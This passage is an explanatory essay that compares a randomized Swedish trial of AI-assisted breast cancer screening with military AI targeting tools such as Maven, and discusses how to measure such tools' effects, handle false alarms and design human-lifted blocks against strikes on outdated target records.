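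Radiologists with the program found 80.5 percent of the cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 percent in the other group, and raised no more false alarms. The share of cancers they missed was therefore about a quarter smaller. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12 percent less common, though that difference could be chance. Earlier results from the trial had shown 44 percent less reading work, according to a January 2026 report by the medical news site ecancer.

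In laboratory experiments, radiologists often followed a program's wrong suggestions. Some in the Swedish trial may have done so too, but the program's help outweighed any such harm. The result suggests that people who work with a tool don't necessarily catch fewer errors overall.

The researchers could establish this because they eventually learned which women had cancer. A missed tumour often causes symptoms before the next screening, and doctors can then count it. The task was also narrow, since every radiologist looked at the same kind of image and answered the same question. The researchers assigned women to the new method at random, so other differences between the groups were unlikely to explain the result.

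Without such a comparison group, even good records of outcomes may not show a tool's effect. Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* (2026) relays figures that Airwars collected on US strikes in Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017. Airwars documented 64 strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths in the two years before; it documented 153 strikes and at least 79 deaths in the two years after. Deaths per strike rose from about 0.4 to 0.5. But during the same period the US government also loosened its targeting rules, let lower-ranking officers approve strikes and used more private contractors, so Maven may have made the strikes more dangerous for civilians, made them less dangerous or had no effect.

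The armed forces could run something closer to the Swedish trial without putting anyone at risk. The agencies have already updated many North Korean target records by hand. If they kept the old versions, they know which entries were outdated and could count how many a new tool flags. They could then divide a current list at random, run the tool on one half, and have experienced analysts examine a sample from both halves in depth. The results would not show how the tool performs against an enemy who tries to fool it, a problem radiologists don't have.

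Lewis also proposes assessing the effects of a strike afterward. In his experience, civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that only copies existing military tasks can repeat such errors faster. He argues that forces that don't assess the effects of operations involving AI cannot know whether their tools make things better or worse. If a strike relied on an outdated record, analysts would need to find out what was really in the building, not only whether the missile hit it. If they record a destroyed school as a destroyed barracks, the tool's error counts as a success, and anyone who later trains or tests a tool on those records will pass the mistake on.

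### Warnings that people override or wait for

An accurate warning helps only if someone acts on it, and commanders reportedly bypassed the warnings before the Minab strike. A warning such as "public map shows an elementary school here" would be harder to dismiss than a notice that a record is old, because the reviewer would have a specific claim to disprove. But if four out of five alarms are false, an officer who overrides all of them will usually be right, and may stop reading them.

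A block is stronger than a warning, but someone must be able to lift it, or a misplaced pin on a map could protect a missile battery indefinitely. That person should not belong to the team that proposed the target, and the reason for lifting the block should stay in the file. If a commander can clear 300 blocks with one order, the blocks are no stronger than warnings. The check also needs people with time to resolve conflicts in the records. Zhang (2026), in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*, reports that the Pentagon cut specialists and is using AI in their place. Those specialists would have been well suited to this work.

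The other danger is that a tool can make targeting less safe because people expect it to warn them and so check less, as some officers reportedly did with Maven before the Minab strike. In the earlier example of reviewers who check less, a tool had to flag more than half of the stale records to be better than no tool. If the Shenzhen results carried over to stale records, CGEarthEye would exceed that threshold at 65 percent, but ChangeFormer would fall short at 47 percent.

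Steven Feldstein, the former State Department official, told O'Connor that design flaws can easily cause outsized problems when machines do so much of the work of combining intelligence. If a checker recognises schools by their playgrounds, it will miss every school without one, and reviewers who rely on it will tend to miss the same schools. Analysts could detect such a pattern by reviewing a random sample of records without seeing the tool's results. If the display also shows "no recent picture" or "public listings not searched" as prominently as a conflict, reviewers are less likely to mistake a check that never ran for one that found nothing.
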